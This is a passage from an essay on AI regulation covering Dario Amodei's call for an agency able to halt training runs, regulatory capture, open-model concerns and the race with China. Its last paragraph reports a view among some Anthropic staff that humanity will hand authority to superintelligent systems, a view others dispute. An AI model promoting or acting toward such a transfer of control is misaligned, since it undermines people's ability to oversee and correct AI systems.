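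Amodei's November essay partly answers this, because he now wants Congress to create an agency that could stop Anthropic's own training runs. On that point he agrees with Karpf more than Karpf's title suggests. But this is still a company's proposal for its own regulation, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it has met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Legislators could adopt the idea of an agency with power over training and get independent advice on where to set the thresholds.

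Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Some of the petition's opponents suspected its backers of trying to change the rules because they were losing ground. Complicated rules can protect large companies. A compliance bill of $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Makers of open models also worry because they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

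Amodei's outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups. Anthropic also says it has never advocated a ban on open models, as Willison notes. These replies are reasonable, but the danger of capture depends on the details of a law that nobody has written yet. A useful test is whether the rules would cost the leading companies more than their smaller rivals. Amodei wants to keep companies liable, which passes this test, because a company trying to protect itself would probably ask for immunity in return for following the rules.

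Another objection, which Anthropic itself raises, is that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year's delay would use up all of it.

The objection is much weaker against limits that also bind the followers. Some followers train their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, so a slower leader would slow them too.

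All these tools are meant for developers that want to keep people in charge but find it expensive. Lotz reports a growing belief among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Others strongly dispute this, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. A developer whose leaders wanted such a transfer would not slow down because its rivals had, and only mandatory rules would keep people in charge there.
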